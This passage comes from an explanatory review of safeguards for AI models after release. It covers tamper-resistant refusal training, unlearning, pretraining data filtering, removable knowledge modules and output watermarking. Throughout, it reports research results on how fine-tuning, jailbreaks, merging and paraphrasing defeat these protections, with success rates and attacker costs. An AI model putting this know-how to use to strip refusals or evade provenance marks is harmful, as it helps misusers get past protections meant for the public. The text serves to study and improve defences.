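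Refusals proved harder to protect, and TAR made them only slightly more durable in its developers' own tests. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. The TAR model was also worse at conversation, scoring 6.3 out of 10 where the original scored 8.1.

### What outside testers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests of TAR and of an earlier method, RepNoise. RepNoise is designed to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into random noise. Its developers had reported that a treated model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. At the time of the re-evaluation, TAR's developers claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but in a later version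 of their paper they claim resistance only to hundreds of steps.

The original RepNoise test removed randomness from the attacks, so an attack that failed once would fail every time. Qi and colleagues allowed randomness and ran each attack five times. At two of the original training settings, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. Two had reportedly failed completely, but the most successful run of each of the three restored the model's biosecurity score to more than 60%. Small changes to the training settings made the attacks more reliable.

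The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had not misreported their results. An average indicates what a typical user will get from fine-tuning a model, but a test of safeguards has to account for attackers, who can try several times and keep the best result.

The re-evaluation also found serious side effects. The TAR model's score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also gave harmful answers to 18.8% of one set of harmful requests outside its protected subject, up from 4.3%. The training meant to make one safeguard more durable had apparently weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

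Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, similar to the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable rating for a model would specify which kinds of tampering it withstands and how much effort a successful attack requires.

According to Casper and colleagues, the best tamper resistance that outside testers had confirmed by 2026 withstood around several hundred steps of adversarial training, although developers of such methods often report far more. Their judgement carries some weight because the co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of the TAR paper, and Peter Henderson, a senior author of the re-evaluation. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is less clear how hard it would be for an attacker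 to obtain suitable training data.

### Newer methods and their limits

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. They also tested the TAR model its developers had published. Its score under the worst attack was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but its accuracy on the general test had fallen from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that fall.

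One defence did much better against mild tampering. Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 steps, with harmful material making up only 2% of the examples, and tuned a defence called Booster to resist it. Booster cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. It gave little protection on any model against the attack at full strength. Such a defence might help a business that fine-tunes on a large collection of documents containing a little harmful text, but it would not help against someone deliberately trying to remove the refusals.

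*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for this difference. Rosati also led the earlier work on RepNoise. The paper introduces SpecDef, a method that makes further training much slower but leaves the model's answers essentially unchanged.

Training resembles walking downhill on a landscape where height represents error. If the slope changes sharply, the walker has to take short steps to avoid overshooting. SpecDef rescales some of the weights so that the slope changes more sharply, then compensates elsewhere so that the model's output stays the same. Even for the best method that uses only the slope, the standard guarantee requires about

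√(2*Ld*²/*ε*) − 1

steps, where *L* measures how sharply the slope can change, *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the goal, and *ε* is the error the trainer will accept. Making *L* a hundred times larger therefore makes the required number of steps about ten times larger.

That can slow down someone who doesn't know about the defence. But Rosati and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can restore fast training, though this makes the model somewhat larger. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, including SpecDef. They conclude that protecting against determined attackers will need a different approach. For now, they recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse.

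An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Kuo and colleagues took models whose developers had hardened them against fine-tuning and attacked them with simple, well-known strategies that don't involve it. On three sets of harmful requests, the attacks' success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete measure of protection, since people who run a model themselves can often bypass its safeguards with less effort than retraining takes.

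### Does it help to make removal more expensive?

A safeguard that an expert can remove may still stop other people, because many would-be misusers have little skill, money or patience, and some will give up at each additional obstacle. Qi and colleagues accept that imperfect defences may make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection against accidental damage would be progress in itself.

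Only one person has to pay to remove a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that a single modified copy can give many users a model with weakened safeguards. If removing the refusals costs $50,000 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost works out to $5 per download. The downloaders also need none of the original attacker's skill.

This kind of sharing is already common. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face associated with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models, and the rest included compressed copies, merges with other models and datasets for removing safeguards. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that included such a model, recommended one or used one by default. Some people may therefore use a model without refusals because it came with an app.

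Download figures suggest a large audience for "uncensored" models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. But about a ninth of those downloads were of one model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer had released without refusal training. The total therefore overstates the demand for models whose safeguards somebody has removed.

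Higher costs should matter more when attackers can't use someone else's copy, for example because they need a model specially trained for an unusual task. People who use a shared copy of one of the largest models avoid the fine-tuning but still have to pay for the hardware.

Tamper resistance added after a model's release cannot stop a determined attacker, however well it works. The developer can build it into a corrected version, but the attacker can start from the original. It may still help honest businesses that adopt the corrected version keep its refusals when they fine-tune it.

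## Can dangerous knowledge be removed later, or must it be left out?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer that wants the knowledge gone can try unlearning on the finished model, or filter the training data so that the next model never learns it.

### How unlearning works

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, its internal representation of the text, and uses them to work out what comes next. Many unlearning methods scramble the representation of a single subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe a leading method called RMU. The developer collects "forget" texts about the dangerous subject and "retain" texts about other things. It then trains the model further to minimise, in simplified form,

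(distance of the forget representations from a random target) + *a* × (distance of the retain representations from their original values).

Shrinking the first distance fills the model's calculations with noise whenever the dangerous subject comes up, while shrinking the second preserves its other abilities. A larger *a* protects those abilities better but may leave more of the dangerous knowledge intact.

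Researchers often test the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each has four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. A separate test on unrelated subjects, such as law and history, measures what else the model has lost. In *RA²* (2026), RMU cut the biology score of Zephyr, an open-weight model, from 63.7% to 27.3%, and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 26.7%.

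O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model can score well without any knowledge of biology. A low score can also mislead, because a model may still contain knowledge that ordinary questions no longer bring out.

### Suppressed or removed?

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three degrees of unlearning. With behavioural suppression, the model stops giving dangerous answers to ordinary prompts, but the knowledge may remain in its weights. A deeper change weakens the knowledge without removing it. True forgetting would hold even against an attacker who has the weights, and according to the survey, nobody has yet achieved it in large language models.

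To test whether dangerous knowledge was removed or only suppressed, researchers train the model further and check whether the knowledge returns. A recovered test score isn't enough to show suppression, because training on virology papers can teach virology to a model that never knew it. Suppression is more likely if the score recovered after little training on texts that didn't contain the answers.

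Tse and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods. Those examples could not have taught the models the subject, so the knowledge must still have been there. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a model treated with the unlearning method RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, after a modest amount of retraining. Some other treated models regained little, but only because unlearning had already severely damaged their general behaviour.

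*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller, more controlled test. The researchers edited a memorised secret out of a model, trying four places in the network, and then trained the model on the secret again. The secret came back within one to three steps, while the unedited model needed two to reach the same level of certainty, so the edits gave almost no protection. But fifty steps of training on text that did not contain the secret failed to restore it, so suppression can survive some kinds of incidental training.

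One way to test whether unlearning has removed knowledge is to compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text each needed to catch up with an ordinary model. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million, depending on how many related articles the researchers had also left out. This gap is hard to explain unless the unlearned model had kept much of its biology knowledge.

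Suppressing dangerous knowledge can be useful in a hosted model even if the knowledge is not fully removed, because most users can only send prompts and cannot retrain the model to recover it. If a jailbreak gets past the classifiers and the refusal training, unlearning may still make the answer useless to the attacker, and the developer can close the account. Customers who can fine-tune the hosted model might recover the knowledge, but the developer can monitor them.

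On an open-weight model, unlearning has to work without support from other safeguards, and it is no more effective than refusals. Further training restores the suppressed knowledge, and copies downloaded before the unlearning still contain it.

### Training a model that never learned the subject

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most thorough public test of filtering training data as a safeguard for open-weight models. The researchers wanted a model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal. They used the WMDP biology questions as a harmless stand-in for the subject.

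Their filter had to process hundreds of millions of documents, so it began with a fast search for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the relevant biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

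The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For another, they used a stricter filter that removed every document the blocklist caught, without checking it with the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part, which contained more specialised text. For a third, they used the strict filter in the main part and the two-stage filter in the final part, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, despite the filtering.

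For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method, much like RMU, makes the model's internal representation of harmful text unrelated to the original one. In a variant, they also simulated attacks on the model's internal calculations during this training. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better on a harder test in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that test.

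Models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning better than models given safeguards after training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of relevant biology for about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two powerful chips. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards added to finished models. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, one such added safeguard, but it left the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject unchanged. Filtering caused no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

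The researchers also tried adding documents full of false biology to the training data. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect the biological vocabulary helped the models guess the answers, even though the claims were false.

Ten thousand training steps still cost an attacker little, so the larger obstacle may be finding good training material. According to *Deep Ignorance*, WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. As with removing refusals, though, one group could do the work and share the result.

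### Does filtering work as well elsewhere?

Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. It scored 30.8% on harmful questions, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on the unfiltered data. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, or about a third. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model knew little about these weapons, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that know a great deal. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

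A filter can work well in testing but poorly on real training data. In one study, the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large language model with written instructions. Adding it as a second check on real training data produced a model that scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. Real documents probably differ too much from the artificial ones.

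Filtering can be more precise than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, so that a model could still learn from the rest of a useful article that contained one dangerous sentence. They removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge and tried to keep related biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, learned so little medicine that an unfiltered model could have matched it with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents produced only about a thirtyfold gap in computation. Both gaps grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

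The same experiments found a much smaller advantage from filtering whole documents than *Deep Ignorance* did. To bring the largest model back to an ordinary level of medical knowledge, an attacker needed only 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, but 13 times as much after token filtering. The two studies used different subjects, models and measures of recovery, so neither study's results will necessarily hold for another model.

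Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made a model better at learning to refuse medical questions, though one might expect a model that knows nothing about a subject to be worse at this. After refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. Document filtering again did worse, and the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

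Filtering seems to have failed in OpenAI's gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI reused filters built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar general ability but without the same cut. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

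This is weaker evidence against filtering than it appears, because the two models may differ in many other ways, and a model trained on half the available biology can still learn a lot of it. Casper and colleagues suggest that success depends on the details of the filter, and complain that developers often do not disclose how much data they removed.

### What a filtered model can still do

A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use it if someone supplies it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, asking each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the summary, because the method interferes with how they process the subject as well as with what they remember. But no defence held when a model was first fine-tuned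 and then given the summary, not even filtering and circuit breaking together.

Unlearning leaves the same gap, as Tse and colleagues point out, because a prompt can supply the information the developer removed. The gap matters more as models increasingly search the web and read documents themselves. *Deep Ignorance* responds that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for facts that are easy to find and understand, but less reassuring if the model can combine several technical papers and explain them to a beginner.

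The developer of a hosted model can control which sources the model searches, and could supply the missing knowledge only to approved biologists by giving them access to a specialist database. Users of an open-weight model can connect it to any source they like.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but has not produced lasting safeguards against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this may be because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while these behaviors don't depend on particular facts. It also reports tests of models from Maini, Goyal and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* (2025), whose developers had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text as one of four steps. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

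Hacking is a difficult case because finding a security hole takes much the same knowledge whether someone wants to exploit it or repair it. Removing that knowledge could make a model worse at ordinary programming. Dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate out in biology. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that much of it rests on specific laboratory findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and that a model learns these from particular documents and may not be able to deduce them. The company, which publishes open-weight models, treats this as a hypothesis. A capable enough model might work out the missing facts from its remaining knowledge.

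Mistakes in filtering are expensive to correct. According to Casper and colleagues, a developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may have to retrain the model from scratch. It could instead try to remove what the filter missed through unlearning, but the removal would be only as durable as unlearning allows.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable module

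Some recent work tries to train models so that dangerous knowledge can be removed later. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the training program always adjusts the virology module but only sometimes adjusts the rest of the network, so the module absorbs most of the specialist knowledge. On ordinary text, the program occasionally switches on a module at random so that the rest of the network learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can switch off or delete the virology module and leave the others in place.

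The researchers tested deleting modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. In a model with 800 million weights, this worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. A developer offering five versions with different combinations of knowledge would need five training runs with filtering but only one with modules.

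Modules also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, filtering let the unlabelled dangerous text through, and the resulting models understood the forbidden subjects about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. With modules, the figure was 60%. The researchers think that once a module has specialised, much of what the network learns from unlabelled text on the same subject ends up in that module. This could make labelling errors less harmful, although a model at 60% is still far from ignorant of the forbidden subjects.

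After brief fine-tuning, the models with deleted modules recovered about as little dangerous knowledge as filtered models did, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method. But the researchers used only about half a million tokens for this attack, roughly a six-hundredth of the number used against the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, and they do not know whether later stages such as refusal training would blur the separation between the modules and the rest of the model. Where dangerous and useful skills overlap heavily, as in hacking, separating them cleanly may be impossible.

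If the method works in leading models, the developer of a hosted model could keep the virology module on for approved researchers and off for everyone else. If misuse appeared, the developer could switch the module off for everyone, a form of removal after release that unlearning has not reliably provided. The developer of an open-weight model would have to delete the module before publishing the weights. In both cases, the developer has to decide before training which subjects need a module.

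## Can a model's output be marked as AI-made after the model is out?

Marking a model's output helps other people recognise what the model made, so that a newspaper can check a suspicious photograph or a social network can label it, but it doesn't limit the model itself. The developer of a hosted model can start marking long after launch, often without changing the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish marking tools at any time, but people who already have a copy of the model decide whether to use them.

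### Metadata, watermarks, classifiers and logs

Signed metadata is a record that travels with a file. The main standard, C2PA, comes from a cross-industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA record can state which tool made a picture, when, and how somebody edited it later. The toolmaker adds a cryptographic signature, so software can detect any change to the record. But anyone can delete the record, and people often delete it by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, screenshots, resizing and changes of file format among the ordinary steps that can remove or break it.

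The server attaches this record after the model generates its output, so the developer of a hosted model can start adding it at any time. OpenAI did so in 2024 for images from DALL·E 3, which it had released in 2023.

A watermark is embedded in the pixels of a picture, the waveform of a recording or the choice of words in a text. It can therefore survive a screenshot or a copy and paste, though it carries less information than metadata. Separate code can add the watermark as the model generates its output, and the developer of a hosted model can switch this code on at any time. Alternatively, the developer can change the weights so that the model produces marked output without extra code. A hosted model's developer could do this after release by swapping the weights on its server, but it seldom needs to. Changing the weights matters mainly for open-weight models, because their users control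 the code.

A classifier looks for typical features of AI-made content, so it needs no mark. Anyone can train one after a model's release, whether the model is hosted or downloaded, and use it on older output. OpenAI previewed one for images in 2024. However, a classifier only judges how closely content resembles AI output, so it may flag a person who happens to write like a chatbot and miss a newer chatbot that writes differently.

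The developer of a hosted model could also store the model's past output and search it for a match to a disputed text. The search would cover only the output the developer had kept, so the developer would have to start logging before anyone needed the logs, which would reduce users' privacy. The developer would have no logs from copies that people run themselves.

### How a text watermark works

Many text watermarks build on a scheme called KGW, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The example here treats every token as one word. As Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) explain in *OpenStamp*, the scheme works like this:

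1. Before each new word, the program combines a secret key with the word or words just before it. The result picks out a fraction *g* of the vocabulary as favoured. The choice looks random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same preceding words always give the same list.
2. The program raises the probability of every favoured word, then picks a word in the usual way.
3. Later, a detector that has the key rebuilds the list for each position in a text and counts how many of the words were on it. It doesn't need the prompt.

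A common setting multiplies the weight of each favoured word by about 7.4 before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the favoured words together had a 25% chance, this raises it to about 71%. But after "The capital of France is", only one continuation makes sense, so the boost changes almost nothing. Favoured words therefore make up less than 71% of actual marked text.

For a text of *T* words, the detector computes

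*z* = (favoured words − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)).

The top of the fraction is the number of favoured words beyond what chance would give, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation.

Suppose *T* = 200 and *g* = 0.25. Someone writing without the key would use about 50 favoured words on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text with 90 favoured words scores *z* = 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a hundred million unmarked texts would score that high, so the text almost certainly came from a program with the key. A text with 60 favoured words scores only about 1.6. About six in 100 unmarked texts would score at least that high by chance, so this score isn't enough to show that a text is marked.

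Editing can lower a score of 6.5 to 1.6. If each list of favoured words depends only on the preceding word, the signal remains only where two neighbouring words are both unchanged. If someone replaces half of the 200 words at random, about 50 neighbouring pairs remain intact. At the original rate of 45%, those pairs contribute 22.5 favoured words. The other 150 positions contribute 37.5 at the chance rate of 25%, which brings the total to 60 and the score to 1.6.

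Short texts also give weak evidence. A 20-word message with nine favoured words has the same 45% rate, but its *z* is only about 2.1.

Researchers usually fix the rate of false alarms and report what share of marked texts the detector finds. Allowing one false alarm per 100 unmarked texts means a threshold of about 2.3, or 65 favoured words in this example. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays at that threshold would flag about 100 of them, so it would need a higher threshold.

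### Switching marks on for a hosted model

Once the developer of a hosted model adds the favoured-word step to its generation code, every later answer carries the mark.

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026) describes a signal that people can't notice but a matching detector can recover after cropping, compression or a screenshot. For text, SynthID draws several candidates for the next word according to the model's own probabilities, then picks one through a knockout tournament in which a secret key helps decide each winner. Averaged over all possible keys, every word keeps the probability the model gave it, so the writing should suffer little. Google ran a large live test of the text watermark on its Gemini chatbot. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025)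 notes that such methods were running in large commercial services by early 2025.

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) compared SynthID with other text watermarks on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found 98.6% of marked passages 200 tokens long. It found 89.0% after a fifth of the tokens were deleted at random, and 81.8% after the passages were translated into French and back. Light paraphrasing by another program cut detection to 57.6%, and heavier paraphrasing cut it to 7.4%. It is therefore easy to catch a student who pastes an answer unchanged, but it may not be if the student first runs the answer through a paraphrasing tool.

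Other developers have since added marks to services that were already running. OpenAI began putting SynthID watermarks into images in May 2026 and into audio in July. In October it announced a text watermark, but only in the EU, where the AI Act requires machine-readable marks. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that the mark covers text from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that companies that use the API can opt in. OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken the mark. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. It is giving researchers access to the detector first.

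In a more direct example of retrofitting, Anthropic is working to add marking to Claude models it has already released, according to its *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content*. Models launched from 2 August 2026 support marking from the start. The watermark covers all text from supported models, including text that customers generate through the API. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* warns that output from older models may carry no mark. A developer may therefore mark some models later than others, even when it runs them on its own servers.

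A mark is useful only if people can check for it. On 7 October, Google opened a standalone detector to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It recognises SynthID marks from four companies' tools (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that the detector will "soon" work with Apple's models too. OpenAI's own public checker looks for both C2PA metadata and SynthID in images, audio files and PDFs.

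If OpenAI's checker finds no signal, the result is inconclusive, because the file may have lost its marks or come from another company's tool. A positive result means that OpenAI's tools processed the file, so a genuine photograph that someone retouched in ChatGPT might also test positive.

Switching on a mark does nothing for older output. A picture that someone made with ChatGPT in April 2026 may still have its C2PA record, but it has no SynthID watermark, and the developer can't add one to copies on other people's computers. Old essays, advertisements and fake photographs will keep circulating unmarked, and more will accumulate the longer a developer waits to start marking.

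### Why the same code fails on a downloaded model

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can skip the step that marks its output. *The Stable Signature* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator whose users could turn off watermarking by disabling a single line of the published code. Metadata is just as easy to avoid, because users can run software that doesn't attach it.

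A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can mark the output on its own servers, even if the developer published the model years earlier.

### Building the watermark into the weights

If the weights themselves produce marked output, there is no separate line of code to delete. *The Stable Signature* introduced such a method for image generators that first create a compressed version of a picture and then turn it into pixels with a part of the network called the decoder. The developer starts with a program that can read a hidden string of ones and zeros from a picture, then fine-tunes only the decoder until every picture contains a chosen string, its signature.

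To test a picture, the developer reads out the string and counts how many digits match the signature. If the signature had 40 digits, for example, an unmarked picture would match about 20 by chance, and only about one in 11 million unmarked pictures would match 36 or more. A developer could also give each group of users a decoder with a different signature, then tell from a picture which group's copy made it.

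One way to mark text is distillation. The developer runs the model with the KGW watermark switched on, then trains a copy to imitate the resulting probabilities until it favours the same words without the watermarking code.

*GaussMark* (2025) needs no training. The developer draws a small random number for each weight in one part of the network and adds it to that weight. These numbers are the secret key *k*, and their typical size is σ. To test a text, the detector works out the direction *v* in which those weights of the original model would have to move to make the text more likely. It then computes

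score = (*k* · *v*) / (σ × length of *v*).

The product *k* · *v* is large when *k* and *v* point the same way, which tends to happen if the marked model wrote the text. For a text written without the key, the score varies around zero just as *z* does, so the developer can set the false-alarm rate precisely. Larger random numbers make detection easier but damage the writing more.

MarkTune, developed by Zhao and colleagues, starts from a weak version of GaussMark and strengthens it with reinforcement learning. Training rewards the model for writing passages with a high detection score, while a penalty keeps the writing close to good human text or to the output of a stronger model. In the test on Qwen3-4B-Base, detection rose from 78.8% with GaussMark to 96.4% with MarkTune, close to SynthID's 98.6%.

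These methods work best if the developer marks the weights before anyone else has them. Bakshi and colleagues state that their method, OpenStamp, can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. OpenStamp adds a pattern to the last layer of the network, and anyone with both the original and marked weights could subtract one from the other to find it. With GaussMark, the same subtraction would reveal the key. Most people who wanted unmarked text could just keep using the original model. Using an unmarked decoder should likewise work against Stable Signature if one is already in circulation.

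A developer could still publish a new version of an open-weight model that adds a mark to its output, and the mark would then appear in the output of honest users who switched. As with refusals added later, this would not change the old copies or anything people had built from them.

### Which changes does a built-in mark survive?

Even a mark that was in the weights from the start has to survive the changes people make after downloading a model, such as compressing it to fit on a smaller computer, fine-tuning it on their own subject or merging it with other models. Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well several built-in watermarks survived such changes in Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. For each change, they generated 100 passages of 200 tokens and measured how many the detector found when it wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked text.

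| Change to the marked model | KGW added by distillation | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Setting half the weights to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merge weighted 90% towards the original | 4% | 10% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |
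| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |

Compression barely affected the marks because it is designed to keep the model's behaviour unchanged. Merging with the unmarked original diluted them, and at the most extreme setting the distilled mark was detected no better than chance. Fine-tuning on general web text quickly erased most of the signal. Fine-tuning on mathematics did less harm, and almost none when it trained only a small add-on to the weights. But this test used passages that continued news articles, and the marks became much weaker in mathematical text.

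Merging with the unmarked original is a harsh test, since most people who merge models start from the published, marked version. It is still a practical concern. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. They found that merging a marked version of a newer Llama model with the original in equal parts cut GaussMark's detection rate from about 89% to 34%, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

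Their remedy resembles tamper-resistant training for refusals. At each step, the training program temporarily mixes the marked model with the unmarked one in random proportions, measures how much of the mark remains, and adjusts the marked model to preserve more of it. With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the new training.

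OpenStamp is more durable in some respects. It chooses its favoured words by the meaning of the preceding text, so a paraphrase tends to keep more of the signal. On Llama 2, its detector found 90.7% of paraphrased passages, compared with 55.0% for GaussMark. After the researchers fine-tuned the marked model to follow instructions, the detector still found every continuation of a news article, but only 69.9% of answers to instructions. People mostly want such answers from a chatbot, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to everyday use.

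Gloaguen and colleagues found that marks may last longer if a model is trained on far more marked text. They distilled KGW into GPT-2, a small older model, using either about 40 million tokens or about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector caught 48% of passages from the lightly trained model and 81% from the heavily trained one, at a 1% false-alarm rate. For a model trained only on marked text from the start, the figure was 91%, but fine-tuning on web text lowered it to 57%. Training a leading model this way would also be expensive.

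Most of these experiments simulate changes that people make to a model for reasons other than removing the mark. Someone trying to remove it can choose the change that damages the mark most, or leave the model alone and paraphrase its output with another, unmarked model. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight release leaves no enforceable way to label content, because users can strip any mark in the weights by fine-tuning, editing the weights or changing how the model generates output.

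### Do unmarked open models make marking pointless?

People who want to deceive can use a tool that doesn't mark its output. Gloaguen and colleagues expect them to turn to open models as those catch up with hosted ones, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many makers of image tools have little incentive to adopt marks. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, a problem that watermarks on ChatGPT's pictures won't address.

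The usual reply is that most AI-made content comes from large services that cooperate, which is plausible given their scale. Google says that more than 180 billion pieces of content carry SynthID, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), but that figure doesn't show what share of all AI-made content is marked. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 modified open models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads. Those counts don't show how much content the models produce, because one download may produce a single picture or a million, and the people who run the models don't report their output.

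Even if the reply is right about volume, a small share of unmarked content could do a large share of the harm. Marking works best where people have no strong reason to hide what they used. For example, someone may share a ChatGPT picture as a joke, and strangers may later pass it on as news. If the mark survives, a social network can label the picture automatically. Marking is worth having for such cases, and it costs the developer of a hosted model relatively little.

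As people see more labels on AI-made pictures, they may come to treat unmarked content as genuine, which would make unmarked fakes more convincing. Signed metadata partly addresses this because it can also be used to authenticate real photographs. A news agency can sign its pictures when it publishes them, and readers can check the signature whether or not the makers of fakes mark theirs.

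## Can misuse be detected once a model is out?

A watermark can show that an AI tool made a picture, but not who asked for it or what else that person was doing. The developer of a hosted model can often find out, because every request passes through its servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't see the requests people make to copies they run themselves, so it has to rely on outside clues.

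### From a logged request to a banned account

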